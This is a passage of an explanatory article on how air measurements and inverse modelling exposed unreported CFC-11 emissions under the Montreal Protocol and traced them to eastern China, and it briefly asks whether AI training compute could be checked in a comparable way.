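# How atmospheric measurements exposed unreported ozone-depleting emissions, and whether AI compute has a comparable check

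## What governments report and what air samples measure

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. This ozone shields life from harmful levels of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987. It entered into force on 1 January 1989 and has 198 parties, according to InforMEA's *Montreal Protocol*. It controls nearly 100 chemicals, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *The Montreal Protocol*. Each group of chemicals has its own timetable, with later deadlines for developing countries. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali and added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. The treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi, collects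 the parties' figures and compares them with the limits.

Atmospheric scientists have paid particular attention to two of the controlled chemicals because their measured emissions exceeded what the reported figures could explain. Manufacturers used CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) mainly to blow insulating foam for buildings and appliances, and to a lesser extent in chillers. World production peaked in the 1980s at about 350,000 tonnes a year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's 2018 factsheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Carbon tetrachloride (CCl4) was a common solvent, a minor fire-extinguishing agent and a raw material for other chlorinated chemicals (Liang, Newman and Reimann, *SPARC Report on the Mystery of Carbon Tetrachloride*, 2016).

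Developed countries had to phase out both CFC-11 and carbon tetrachloride by 1 January 1996, and developing countries by 1 January 2010, with possible exemptions for essential uses. The schedules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* for CFC-11 and *Annex B* for carbon tetrachloride. Factories still legally make large amounts of carbon tetrachloride because other chemical processes need it as an ingredient.

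### What each party declares

Article 7 of the treaty requires every party to send the Secretariat figures each year. Under the current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7*, a party reports how much of each substance it produced, used to make other chemicals, destroyed by approved technologies, imported and exported. The figures are due within nine months of the end of the year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists 197 of 198 parties, all except Armenia, as having reported for 2024, though only 170 met the deadline.

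The two quantities that the treaty limits follow from these entries by simple arithmetic. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* defines them:

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another one. The deduction for feedstock assumes that the process transforms the chemical completely, so none of it reaches the ozone layer. The original 1987 wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* subtracted only the amount destroyed. "Production" and "consumption" now have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. A country can run a large chemical plant and still have zero production if all of the plant's output is used as feedstock. Its consumption measures net new supply, whether or not anyone has used the chemical yet.

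Under the instructions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, governments enter gross totals in tonnes and leave the deductions to the Secretariat. The Secretariat then multiplies each amount by the substance's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the damage it does per tonne relative to CFC-11. For carbon tetrachloride, the treaty uses an ODP of 1.1.

Take an invented country with one carbon tetrachloride plant and follow it through two years.

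| Tonnes of carbon tetrachloride | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Destroyed | 300 | 300 |
| Used as feedstock | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Production, as the treaty defines it | 700 | 0 |
| Imports | 200 | 0 |
| Exports | 400 | 0 |
| Consumption, as the treaty defines it | 500 | 0 |

In the first year, production is 700 tonnes after the deductions, and trade brings consumption down to 500. Multiplied by the weight of 1.1, these become 770 and 550 ODP-tonnes. The limit on both has been zero for every party since 2010, so the government would have to cite an exemption, such as the one for laboratory use, or explain the excess to the treaty's Implementation Committee. In the second year, the plant makes the same amount, but the remaining 700 tonnes also go into feedstock and the country stops trading. Its production and consumption then both count as zero, so it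 complies.

The real figures for carbon tetrachloride resemble the second column. The Ozone Secretariat reports that producers made 352,946 tonnes in 2024, or about 353 gigagrams (Gg; one gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). Of this, 319,093 tonnes were used as feedstock in the producing countries and 23,843 tonnes were exported for feedstock use, which a fuller version of the formula also deducts. Producers destroyed another 10,841 tonnes. The three deductions exceed the year's output by about 800 tonnes, which is possible because a country can destroy or export material from older stocks. The Secretariat allows for negative values for this reason. The world's factories therefore made about 353 Gg of a phased-out chemical, while production as the treaty defines it was roughly zero. The accuracy of that second figure depends almost entirely on the deductions being right.

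### What the count leaves out

Article 7 requires governments to report emissions of only one substance, HFC-23, which escapes from certain refrigerant factories. Separate decisions cover process agents, which are chemicals that assist a reaction without being its raw material. Four parties (China, the European Union, Israel and the United States) still report on these uses, and their emission ceilings total 509 tonnes a year. Governments do not have to report any other emissions, including carbon tetrachloride that leaks from feedstock plants.

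Anyone who wants to know how much escapes must therefore estimate it. A bottom-up estimate starts from reported production and use and adds assumptions about leakage. Liang and colleagues describe how a 2014 international scientific assessment did this for carbon tetrachloride. The lower estimate counted as emissions only what was neither used as feedstock nor destroyed. The upper estimate added a 2 per cent leak from feedstock use and assumed that destruction was only 75 per cent effective. For the invented country's second year, the lower method gives zero, as do the treaty's figures. The upper method gives 269 tonnes, of which 194 leaked from feedstock use and 75 survived destruction. If the plant leaks 5 per cent instead of 2, the true emission is about double the upper estimate, but the country's reported figures stay the same.

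Some gas never appears in governments' reports. A chemical plant can generate carbon tetrachloride unintentionally while making something else, and the parties agreed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/12* that "insignificant quantities" from inadvertent production, unreacted feedstock or handling fall outside the definition of a controlled substance. The decision sets no figure for "insignificant" and only urges parties to keep such releases small. Governments report by-product that a plant captures, but have no comparable entry for by-product that escapes through a vent. For 2025, the Netherlands reported 1.6 ODP-tonnes of carbon tetrachloride that a process had generated by accident and that is now stored awaiting destruction.

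The treaty's definition also excludes chemicals inside manufactured products. A refrigerator with CFC-11 in its foam can cross a border without changing either country's reported consumption, and the gas then leaks out over many years. NOAA put the bank, the stock of CFC-11 in existing foam and equipment, at roughly 1,000 Gg in 2018. Emissions from the bank are expected and break no rule, and they can come from a country that produces no CFC-11.

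An officer in each government fills in and signs the reporting forms, and the Secretariat works from those entries. Its 2026 report lists eight cases of possible excess consumption for 2024 that earlier reviews had left open, five of which were closed when the party corrected its own figure. Mozambique, for example, had reported HFC consumption equivalent to 1,184,182 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 655,255, and later corrected the figure to 652,110. There is no reason to think the correction was dishonest, and the case shows that the Secretariat does catch reported figures that exceed a limit, but both figures came from the same government.

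Trade allows a partial cross-check, since one country's export is another's import. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the tonnage they shipped in 2024. Importers, for whom naming the source is voluntary, named it for 72 per cent. Comparing their reports can expose a shipment that only one side declared, but it cannot detect a banned chemical that a factory makes secretly and sells domestically.

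### How scientists measure the air

A top-down estimate starts from the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere. Scientists can calculate how much gas entered the atmosphere if they know how much is there, how fast that amount is changing and how quickly natural processes remove it. The calculation uses no production reports, so it is independent of governments, but it relies on an assumed removal rate, and an error in that rate causes an error in the estimate.

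The concentrations are so small that scientists state them in parts per trillion (ppt), where 1 ppt is one molecule of the gas in every million million molecules of air. Carbon tetrachloride peaked at about 105 ppt around 1990. Concentration is the amount of a gas in the air at a given time, while emissions, measured in gigagrams, are the amount added over a period. Concentrations fall when emissions are smaller than the amount natural processes remove, so they can fall even while emissions continue.

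Two networks supply most of the long records. One belongs to NOAA, which derived its global CFC-11 figures from 12 remote sites, because air sampled beside a factory or landfill mostly reflects local emissions rather than the hemisphere's. At some stations, instruments analyse the air on the spot. Staff also fill flasks and send them to a laboratory. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii they do this weekly, in pairs, so that each flask can be checked against the other. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses results from three measurement systems. Two analyse flasks with different kinds of detector, and the third consists of the on-site instruments. A fault in one system would appear as a disagreement with the other two.

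The other network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), also measures air at surface stations around the world. It has the longest carbon tetrachloride record, which goes back to the late 1970s, while NOAA's begins in the mid-1990s.

Measurements from different stations are comparable only if they are calibrated to the same standard. Each network therefore calibrates all its instruments to one scale, in effect a set of reference gases of known concentration. NOAA and AGAGE use different scales. For carbon tetrachloride, Liang and colleagues found that NOAA's values were 3 to 4 per cent higher than AGAGE's in 2000 and 1 to 2 per cent higher in 2015.

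A top-down estimate depends heavily on the slope of the record, so a constant offset between the two networks would hardly matter, but a shrinking one matters a little. For a gas at somewhat under 100 ppt, a drift of two percentage points over 15 years comes to between 0.1 and 0.2 ppt a year. The measured decline in 2011 and 2012 was 1.1 to 1.4 ppt a year, so the networks disagree about the decline by about a tenth. That is tolerable, and separate scales also have an advantage, because when both records show the same change, a mistake in one set of reference gases cannot be the cause.

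These measurements are a useful check on governments because the gas spreads far from where it was released. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere on average, long enough for winds to spread it across both hemispheres. Even if a government keeps inspectors out of a factory, scientists can sample the factory's emissions from outside the country without the government's consent. Montzka and colleagues compared polluted air at Mauna Loa with calculations of the path the air had taken over the previous 30 days, and linked it to eastern Asia, on the far side of the Pacific.

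Air samples are an incomplete check on compliance because they measure emissions, while the treaty limits production. A molecule of CFC-11 from a demolished building is identical to one from a clandestine plant, and carbon tetrachloride may have leaked from a legal feedstock process. A gap between the top-down and bottom-up figures is good evidence that something is missing from the accounts or from the science, but further evidence is needed to establish which, and whether anyone has broken a rule.

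Rules have begun to require developers of the largest AI models to declare how much computation they used in training, and those figures, too, are self-reported. Does training a model leave a trace outside the developer's control, like the CFC-11 in the air over Hawaii, that others could use to work out how much computation was used?

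## How air samples showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen

The concentration of CFC-11 at remote stations had been falling since the mid-1990s, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast. Montzka and colleagues published this finding in May 2018 and concluded that global emissions had risen by about 13 Gg a year, roughly a quarter, while reported production was close to zero. Inferring higher emissions from a slower decline is mostly a matter of accounting for how much CFC-11 enters and leaves the atmosphere.

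### From a concentration to an emission figure

Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, attribute about 98 per cent of CFC-11's loss from the atmosphere to ultraviolet sunlight, which breaks the molecule apart in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up. They also rule out any large natural source, because air trapped in old polar snow before industrial production began contains no measurable CFC-11.

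The total mass of the gas in the atmosphere, which scientists call the burden, therefore changes for two reasons only. Emissions add to it and sunlight takes away from it:

change in burden per year = emissions − burden ÷ lifetime

In symbols this is dB/dt = E − B/τ, where B is the burden, E is emissions and τ is the lifetime, meaning the burden divided by the amount lost each year. The stations measure the concentration, which gives both B and its yearly change. Anyone who has a value for τ can then solve for the emissions:

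E = dB/dt + B/τ

If emissions stopped, the burden would shrink by 1/τ each year, or a little under 2 per cent for CFC-11. A slower decline means that new gas is replacing part of what sunlight destroys. Chipperfield and colleagues put the peak concentration at about 265 ppt around 1994. At that concentration the atmosphere destroys roughly 112 Gg a year, so the concentration had to fall once emissions dropped below that amount.

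The equation uses masses, so concentrations have to be converted. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a unit for counting molecules), so 1 ppt of CFC-11 is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles. One mole of CFC-11 weighs 137.4 grams, so 1 ppt weighs about 24.3 Gg. Chipperfield and colleagues equate 120 Gg of CFC-11 with 15 ppt of chlorine. Each CFC-11 molecule contains three chlorine atoms, so that is 5 ppt of CFC-11, which also gives about 24 Gg per ppt.

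The table below applies the equation to the two periods that Montzka and colleagues compared, with their lifetime of 57.5 years.

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical concentration (ppt) | 248 | 231 |
| Burden (Gg) | 6,026 | 5,613 |
| Destroyed each year (Gg) | 104.8 | 97.6 |
| Yearly fall in concentration (ppt) | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Yearly fall in burden (Gg) | 51.0 | 24.3 |
| Emissions needed to explain the fall (Gg a year) | 53.8 | 73.3 |

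In the earlier period, sunlight destroyed about 105 Gg of CFC-11 a year, but the atmospheric burden shrank by only 51 Gg a year. Emissions must therefore have been about 54 Gg a year, and Montzka and colleagues published a figure of 54 ± 3 Gg. (Margins here and below are one standard deviation.) In the later period, sunlight destroyed slightly less CFC-11 because there was less of it, but the burden shrank by less than half as much as before, so emissions must have risen.

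The hand calculation gives 73 Gg for the later period, while the published figure is 67 ± 3. The published figure is an average for the calendar years 2014 to 2016, which share only 18 months with the hand calculation's period of mid-2015 to mid-2017. A fall of 1.26 ppt a year instead of 1.0 would bring the calculated figure down to 67. The calculation also assumes that the whole atmosphere has the concentration measured at the ground. Air in the stratosphere left the ground some years earlier, so in 2016 it probably still reflected the faster decline of previous years, and the total amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would have fallen slightly more than the surface measurements imply. The measured fall of 1.0 ppt also has a margin of error of 0.2 ppt, equivalent to about 5 Gg of emissions, so the two results are compatible.

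### What the 2018 paper found

Montzka and colleagues replaced the single well-mixed atmosphere with a box model, which divides the air into three large volumes and tracks the gas that passes between them. The boxes are the lower atmosphere of the Northern Hemisphere, the lower atmosphere of the Southern Hemisphere, and the stratosphere above both. Air moves between the two lower boxes on a timescale of 1.1 years, and between them and the stratosphere on one of two years. The model puts 95 per cent of emissions into the northern box and destroys CFC-11 only in the stratosphere. The researchers then looked for the emissions that make the model reproduce the measured concentrations.

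As a check, they repeated the work with a 12-box model, which divides the atmosphere into four latitude bands and three vertical layers. It estimates emissions for each season, with no prior assumption about their size.

| Year | Emissions, three-box model (Gg) | Emissions, 12-box model (Gg) | Reported production, all uses (Gg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 51.1 ± 4.7 | 50.9 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 53.2 ± 3.5 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
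| 2012 | 50.9 ± 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 ± 5.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 ± 2.3 | 68.8 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 64.8 ± 2.2 | 64.9 | no figure |
| 2016 | 68.0 ± 6.4 | 67.2 | no figure |

The models' estimates differ for 2013, though by less than the margin of error, and agree closely on a jump in emissions in 2014. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, so emissions of around 50 Gg were expected even with almost no production. The increase was surprising because, with little new CFC-11 going into products, the leaking stock and its emissions should have been shrinking.

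Earlier scientific assessments had projected that the decline in CFC-11 concentration would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002. Instead, the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 ppt a year for a decade, which implied roughly constant emissions in the box model. Montzka and colleagues took this as a sign that CFC-11's sources and losses were not fully understood. After 2012, the gap between projection and measurement became much wider.

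Detecting a change of about 1 ppt a year in a gas at more than 230 ppt, which is less than half of one per cent, requires very consistent measurement. After NOAA upgraded a detector in 2009, the two flasks in a pair typically agreed to within 0.25 ppt, or 0.1 per cent. To test how much the result depended on the choice of stations, the researchers recalculated the global average from random selections of the 12 sites, requiring only that more than one site be in the Southern Hemisphere. The averages varied by 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, which corresponds to emissions of 1.5 to 3 Gg a year. Because the change accumulates, three years of the slower decline would leave the concentration about 3 ppt higher than the earlier rate would have, a difference at least 15 times the uncertainty in the average.

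All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown, but they share one set of reference gases, so the separate AGAGE network provides stronger confirmation. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that average emissions were higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012 by 11 ± 3 Gg a year using one network's data and 17 ± 3 Gg a year using the other's. Their summary and main text differ on which network gave which figure. Despite the gap between the two estimates, neither record is compatible with constant emissions if air circulation stayed the same.

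Two other records need no air samples because they measure the infrared light that CFC-11 absorbs. A satellite instrument that observes the air between 5.5 and 10.5 kilometres showed CFC-11 declining by about 1.2 per cent a year, then by about 0.5 per cent a year after 2012. A spectrometer on the Jungfraujoch in Switzerland, which measures all the CFC-11 overhead, showed the decline slowing from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent a year. The satellite's concentrations are lower than those from the ground networks, so the absolute values are less useful here, but both records show the same change at about the same time.

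### The hemispheres and Mauna Loa

Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator. The north therefore always has slightly more CFC-11 than the south, and the difference grows when emissions grow. The difference had been shrinking along with emissions since the 1980s, but after 2012 it rose by about 50 per cent. Chipperfield and colleagues give a difference of 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. NOAA had last recorded differences that large nearly two decades earlier, when emissions, as estimated by the box model, were about the same as in 2014–2016.

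The difference between the hemispheres is measured from the same flasks as the global trend, but the trend depends on the sum of the two hemispheres' readings. An error that raised all readings equally would therefore alter the trend but not the difference. In the three-box model, one set of emissions reproduces both.

The north–south difference in CFC-11 could also grow without any new emissions if air began to cross the equator more slowly. Montzka and colleagues tested this with two refrigerants, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, which also come mainly from the north. If mixing had slowed, their north–south differences would have grown out of proportion to their emissions. They did not, so the researchers concluded that the mixing time between the hemispheres had changed by less than 10 per cent. It would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years to explain the CFC-11 readings. They also considered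 whether the sources had moved, but industry has shifted towards lower latitudes over the decades, which would narrow the difference.

The difference between the hemispheres is better evidence that emissions rose than of how much they rose. Over the record since 1978, each extra 100 Gg of yearly emissions goes with a difference 3.6 ppt larger. At that rate, an extra 13 Gg should have added about 0.5 ppt, but the difference grew by about 1 ppt. Some of the three-dimensional models that the team later ran produced a larger increase than the measured one and others a smaller one, depending on where in the hemisphere they placed the emissions and how fast they mixed the air. El Niño can also change the difference between individual tropical stations by up to 0.5 ppt, although averaging over whole hemispheres reduces the effect.

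Mauna Loa provided another kind of evidence. In autumn, winds regularly bring polluted air from Eurasia to the observatory, and little air comes down from the stratosphere to affect the readings. The polluted air carries HCFC-22, carbon monoxide and the solvent dichloromethane. HCFC-22 and dichloromethane had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only in 2013. From then on, flasks with high HCFC-22 readings tended to have high CFC-11 readings too.

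The other gases serve as a control because they show that polluted air was already reaching Hawaii before 2013. A change in the winds therefore cannot explain why CFC-11 started to vary with them. The air must have picked up CFC-11 that it had not carried before. The path calculations pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify a country from that distance.

The Mauna Loa measurements are also hard to explain by an error in the global calculation. Comparing flasks doesn't require a box model or an estimate of CFC-11's lifetime, and a fault in the reference gases would not make CFC-11 rise and fall with dichloromethane from week to week. The comparison is little help in estimating total global emissions, because a single station downwind of one region cannot measure what the rest of the world emits.

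### Could the circulation of the air explain it?

Montzka and colleagues spent much of their paper on another possible explanation for the slower decline in CFC-11, a change in atmospheric circulation. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 only high in the stratosphere, so the loss depends on how fast the circulation carries the gas up there and brings depleted air back down. If the circulation weakened, less of this depleted air would reach the ground, and the surface concentration would fall more slowly even with constant emissions. A box model with a fixed circulation would then show an increase in emissions that had not occurred.

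By the equation, if emissions had stayed at 54 Gg a year while the burden shrank by 24 Gg a year, the atmosphere would have destroyed only 78 Gg a year instead of 98. The lifetime of CFC-11 would have had to rise from 57.5 to about 72 years within a few years. The circulation does change, but a change that large should also have affected other gases that break down in the stratosphere. Several of them did increase faster or decline more slowly in 2015, which suggests that the circulation contributed something that year. In 2016 their rates stayed level or fell back, while CFC-11 kept its slower decline.

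For a more direct test, Montzka and colleagues used two three-dimensional models of atmospheric chemistry and climate. They constrained the models with records of actual winds and temperatures, so that the simulated circulation varied as the real one had. They then changed the emissions and the weather separately.

| Emissions after 2012 | Weather after 2012 | Simulated decline in CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
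| Rising, as the three-box model had calculated | As it occurred | Slower than measured |
| Rising, as the three-box model had calculated | The weather of 2012, repeated every year | Close to measured |
| Held at the 2012 level | As it occurred | Faster than measured |

With the real weather and the full rise in emissions, the simulated concentration fell too slowly. The circulation was therefore slowing the decline somewhat, and the box model had counted this effect as emissions. Repeating the weather of 2012 removed most of the mismatch, as expected, because the box model assumes an unchanging circulation. With the real weather and constant emissions, the simulated concentration fell too quickly, so the circulation could explain only part of the slowdown.

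The researchers judged that the box model might have overstated the rise by as much as half, which would leave about 6 or 7 Gg a year. The hemispheric difference also suggested that emissions had risen, since it did not grow in any simulation with constant emissions. The researchers did not give a precise correction because its size varied with the model and the weather record.

Later work traced much of this fluctuation to the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator switch from easterly to westerly and back over two to three years. In *The Stratospheric Quasi-Biennial Oscillation Influence on Trace Gases at the Earth's Surface*, Ray, Portmann and colleagues used a model to follow its effects downwards. The oscillation changes how much CFC-11 the tropical stratosphere destroys, and the air left with more or less CFC-11 takes about three years to reach the ground.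 NOAA's *Stratospheric variability influences emissions levels at Earth's surface, study says* describes the oscillation as the main driver of variation in such gases over periods of one to five years.

To test how much this could distort an emission estimate, Ray and colleagues fed smoothly changing emissions into their model, then calculated emissions from the simulated surface concentrations as if these were measurements. The results were 5 to 15 Gg a year too high or too low. An error of that size could produce an apparent rise of 13 Gg from one year to the next with no change in emissions, so a single high year for CFC-11 would have been weak evidence of a real increase. Over several years the errors largely cancel, because the winds reverse. The 2018 comparison used a three-year average and an eleven-year average, which gives some protection, though three years is barely one full wind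 cycle. The model also usually got the timing of the effect at the ground wrong, so researchers could not simply use it to correct the estimate for a particular year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, extended the method to cover all changes in the circulation, including those with other causes. They put a smooth emission history into two three-dimensional models, which used different wind records, and applied the three-box calculation to the simulated concentrations to estimate emissions. Any difference between these estimates and the smooth history had to come from the circulation, so they subtracted it from the estimates based on real measurements.

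The year-to-year errors averaged about 5 Gg and reached 16 Gg in one of the models. Over periods of four to five years, however, the two models' corrections typically differed by only about 1 Gg a year. After correction, emissions averaged 56 Gg a year in 2008–2012 and 69 Gg a year in 2014–2018, an increase of 13 ± 7 Gg a year. The circulation had inflated the estimates for 2014–2016, but by less than the 2018 paper had allowed for, so Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to account for around half of the rise.

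The correction also largely explained why emissions had seemed constant between 2002 and 2012. The stratospheric circulation had sped up in 2000, for reasons scientists do not fully understand, and the effect faded over the following six years. While it lasted, it brought extra depleted air down to the surface, which made emissions at the start of the period look lower than they were. The corrected estimates fall by about 2 per cent a year over the decade, closer to what a slowly emptying stock of old foam would produce, and then rise after 2012.

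On its own, the estimated increase of 13 ± 7 Gg is not conclusive, since it is slightly less than two standard deviations from zero. The hemispheric difference and the Mauna Loa readings strengthen the case because they also point to an increase and respond differently to the circulation. All three reversed together in 2019, when corrected emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg from the year before, the hemispheric difference shrank to about 2.1 ppt, and CFC-11 at Mauna Loa stopped varying with the other pollutants, even though polluted air from Asia still arrived. A shift in the stratospheric winds might make emissions appear to fall, but it would not remove CFC-11 from polluted air while leaving HCFC-22 and dichloromethane in it.

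### Why the change is better known than the level

Published figures for CFC-11 emissions in the mid-2010s differ by as much as emissions rose. The 2018 paper gives 67 Gg a year and the 2021 paper gives 69. Chipperfield and colleagues also quote 74 Gg from AGAGE's measurements and 80 Gg from NOAA's, for 2014–2017. Much of the spread comes from the atmospheric lifetime assumed for CFC-11. The two highest figures are based on 52 years, the standard best estimate, and the lower ones on 54 to 57.5 years, chosen to match particular three-dimensional models.

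The plausible range of lifetimes is even wider, from 43 to 67 years. In the hand calculation for 2002–2012, a lifetime of 43 years gives emissions of 89 Gg a year, and a lifetime of 67 years gives 39 Gg. That difference of 50 Gg a year is almost four times the reported increase, which raises the question of how the increase could be detected.

They could because a wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods by nearly the same amount. Writing the equation for each period and subtracting one from the other gives:

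E₂ − E₁ = (dB₂/dt − dB₁/dt) + (B₂ − B₁)/τ

The first bracket contains only measured trends and comes to 26.7 Gg a year with the figures from the hand calculation. The lifetime appears only in the last term, where it divides the 413 Gg difference between the two burdens rather than the whole 6,000. This term subtracts 9.6 Gg from the rise for a lifetime of 43 years and 6.2 Gg for 67 years. The calculated increase is therefore between about 17 and 21 Gg a year across the range of lifetimes. It is larger than the published 13 because the dates differ. Montzka and colleagues found the same with their box model, where the range of lifetimes adds only 1.5 Gg to the uncertainty of the increase. In their 2021 paper, they give a margin of 10 Gg for the level of emissions in any year, most of it from the lifetime, but leave the lifetime out of the margin for changes over a few years.

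The percentage increase in emissions is less certain than the increase in gigagrams because it depends on the estimated starting level. In the 2018 paper, the rise is 25 ± 13 per cent if CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years and 21 ± 11 per cent if the lifetime is 52 years. Megan Lickley's team later estimated the lifetime at 49 years, according to the trade news site Cooling Post. This shorter lifetime would raise the estimated level of emissions and so reduce the percentage further, but it would have little effect on the increase in gigagrams.

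Errors cancel only if they stay the same from one period to the next. Errors from varying atmospheric circulation do not, so circulation caused the researchers more trouble than the lifetime of CFC-11 did. Errors from a slow drift in the reference gases would not cancel either. Between 2008 and 2012, one set of NOAA's instruments recorded CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did, enough to alter calculated emissions by about 5 Gg a year. The disagreement became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016. NOAA checks the stability of a second set of instruments by repeatedly analysing air stored in eight steel cylinders. It estimated the total drift between 2010 and 2017 at less than 0.1 ppt, which would change calculated emissions by less than 0.5 Gg a year.

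## How the new CFC-11 was traced to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country the CFC-11 in its polluted air came from. Air mixes as it crosses the Pacific, and it arrives with at most about 3 ppt more CFC-11 than the background (Hu, Montzka and colleagues, 2022, *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*). *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used two stations much closer to the source: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. It used inverse modelling, which combines measured concentrations with wind data to estimate the emissions that best explain the measurements, and concluded that emissions from eastern mainland China had roughly doubled.

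### From pollution peaks to emissions

Near an industrial region, the concentration of CFC-11 rises and falls depending on where the air came from. Air from the open ocean gives a steady background reading, while air that has recently crossed factories and cities produces a peak above it. Weekly flask samples would miss most of these peaks, so the stations need instruments that sample the air many times a day. The peaks at Gosan and Hateruma had grown since 2013, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, an article by members of the research team.

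The researchers first subtract the background, which was about 230 ppt in these years, to leave the CFC-11 that the air picked up over the previous days or weeks. Sunlight destroys almost none of it in so short a time, so the height of a peak does not depend on the gas's uncertain lifetime. Subtracting the background also removes most of the effect of changes in the stratospheric winds, which complicated the global estimate. But if the background is set 1 ppt too low, every peak will be 1 ppt too high. Hu and colleagues found that their global total depended on which readings they treated as background, although each region's share of the total did not.

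Researchers then use a transport model to work out where the air in each peak had been. For every measurement, they release thousands of imaginary particles at the station and move them backwards in time along the recorded winds. In *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues traced batches of 30,000 particles back 12 days. Every 15 minutes, the model recorded which particles were within 100 metres of the ground, where air picks up emissions, and mapped them onto a grid of cells about 25 kilometres wide. The resulting map, called a footprint, shows how sensitive one measurement is to emissions from each place.

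CFC-11 does not react with anything on the way, so doubling a region's emissions doubles its contribution to a peak. The whole problem can therefore take a linear form:

y = Hx + ε

Here y is the list of measured peaks, in ppt above the background, and x is the list of unknown emissions from each region. The sensitivity matrix H comes from the transport model and has a row for each measurement and a column for each region. The term ε stands for errors in the measurements, the background and the simulated winds.

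Solving this for x is usually difficult. Hu and colleagues, for instance, estimated monthly emissions for cells one degree of latitude and longitude wide, which gave them far more unknowns than their measurements could determine. Many maps of emissions would have fitted the data equally well, including absurd ones with negative emissions in some cells. Researchers therefore start with a first guess, called the prior, and state how wrong it might be. Hu and colleagues' basic prior distributed global emissions of 67 Gg a year in proportion to population, with a more detailed map for the United States.

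A Bayesian calculation then adjusts the prior until the simulated peaks match the measured ones as well as the errors allow. In its simplest form, it looks for the emissions that make this sum as small as possible:

sum of (measured peak − simulated peak)² ÷ (error of the peak)² + sum of (emissions − prior)² ÷ (error of the prior)²

The first part penalises emissions that fit the measurements badly, and the second penalises emissions far from the prior. The stated errors determine the weight of each part. If all the errors are normally distributed, the result is the most probable set of emissions given the measurements and the prior.

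### An example with two regions and two stations

Suppose that a coastal region emits 10 Gg of CFC-11 a year and an inland region emits 4 Gg, but the researchers know neither figure. They have a station on an island downwind of the coast and another on a mountain closer to the inland region. Their transport model gives the following sensitivities, with peaks in ppt and emissions in Gg a year:

island peak = 2.0 × coastal emissions + 0.5 × inland emissions

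mountain peak = 0.5 × coastal emissions + 1.0 × inland emissions

The measured peaks average 22 ppt on the island and 9 ppt on the mountain. If the measurements and the model were perfect, the two equations would have a single solution, 10 and 4, and the researchers would not need a prior estimate.

Suppose each average peak has an error of 2 ppt, and the prior is 5 ± 5 Gg for both regions. Emissions of 5 Gg each would produce peaks of only 12.5 and 7.5 ppt. The calculation therefore raises the coastal emissions, which affect the island most, and slightly lowers the inland ones. The table shows the result, and how it changes if the mountain station is missing or the inland prior is much too high.

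| Stations used | Prior for the inland region (Gg a year) | Coastal estimate (true value 10) | Inland estimate (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island and mountain | 5 ± 5 | 9.7 ± 1.2 | 4.5 ± 2.1 |
| Island and mountain | 15 ± 5 | 9.1 ± 1.2 | 6.3 ± 2.1 |
| Island only | 5 ± 5 | 9.3 ± 1.5 | 6.1 ± 4.9 |
| Island only | 15 ± 5 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 15.5 ± 4.9 |

Tripling the initial guess for inland emissions raises the inland estimate by less than 2 Gg when the calculation uses both stations. Without the mountain station, the inland estimate stays close to the initial guess, and its margin of error hardly shrinks. A bad guess then also makes the coastal estimate less accurate, because the calculation attributes part of the peak measured on the island to the inland region.

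Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with real measurements. In 18 of their 23 inversions, they added 20 Gg a year to the prior for one region in one of the two periods they compared. The results for Asia, North America and Europe stayed consistent whichever region received the extra emissions. The results for South America, Africa and Australia depended strongly on the prior, because few of the air samples had recently passed over those continents.

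### The rise that Gosan and Hateruma revealed

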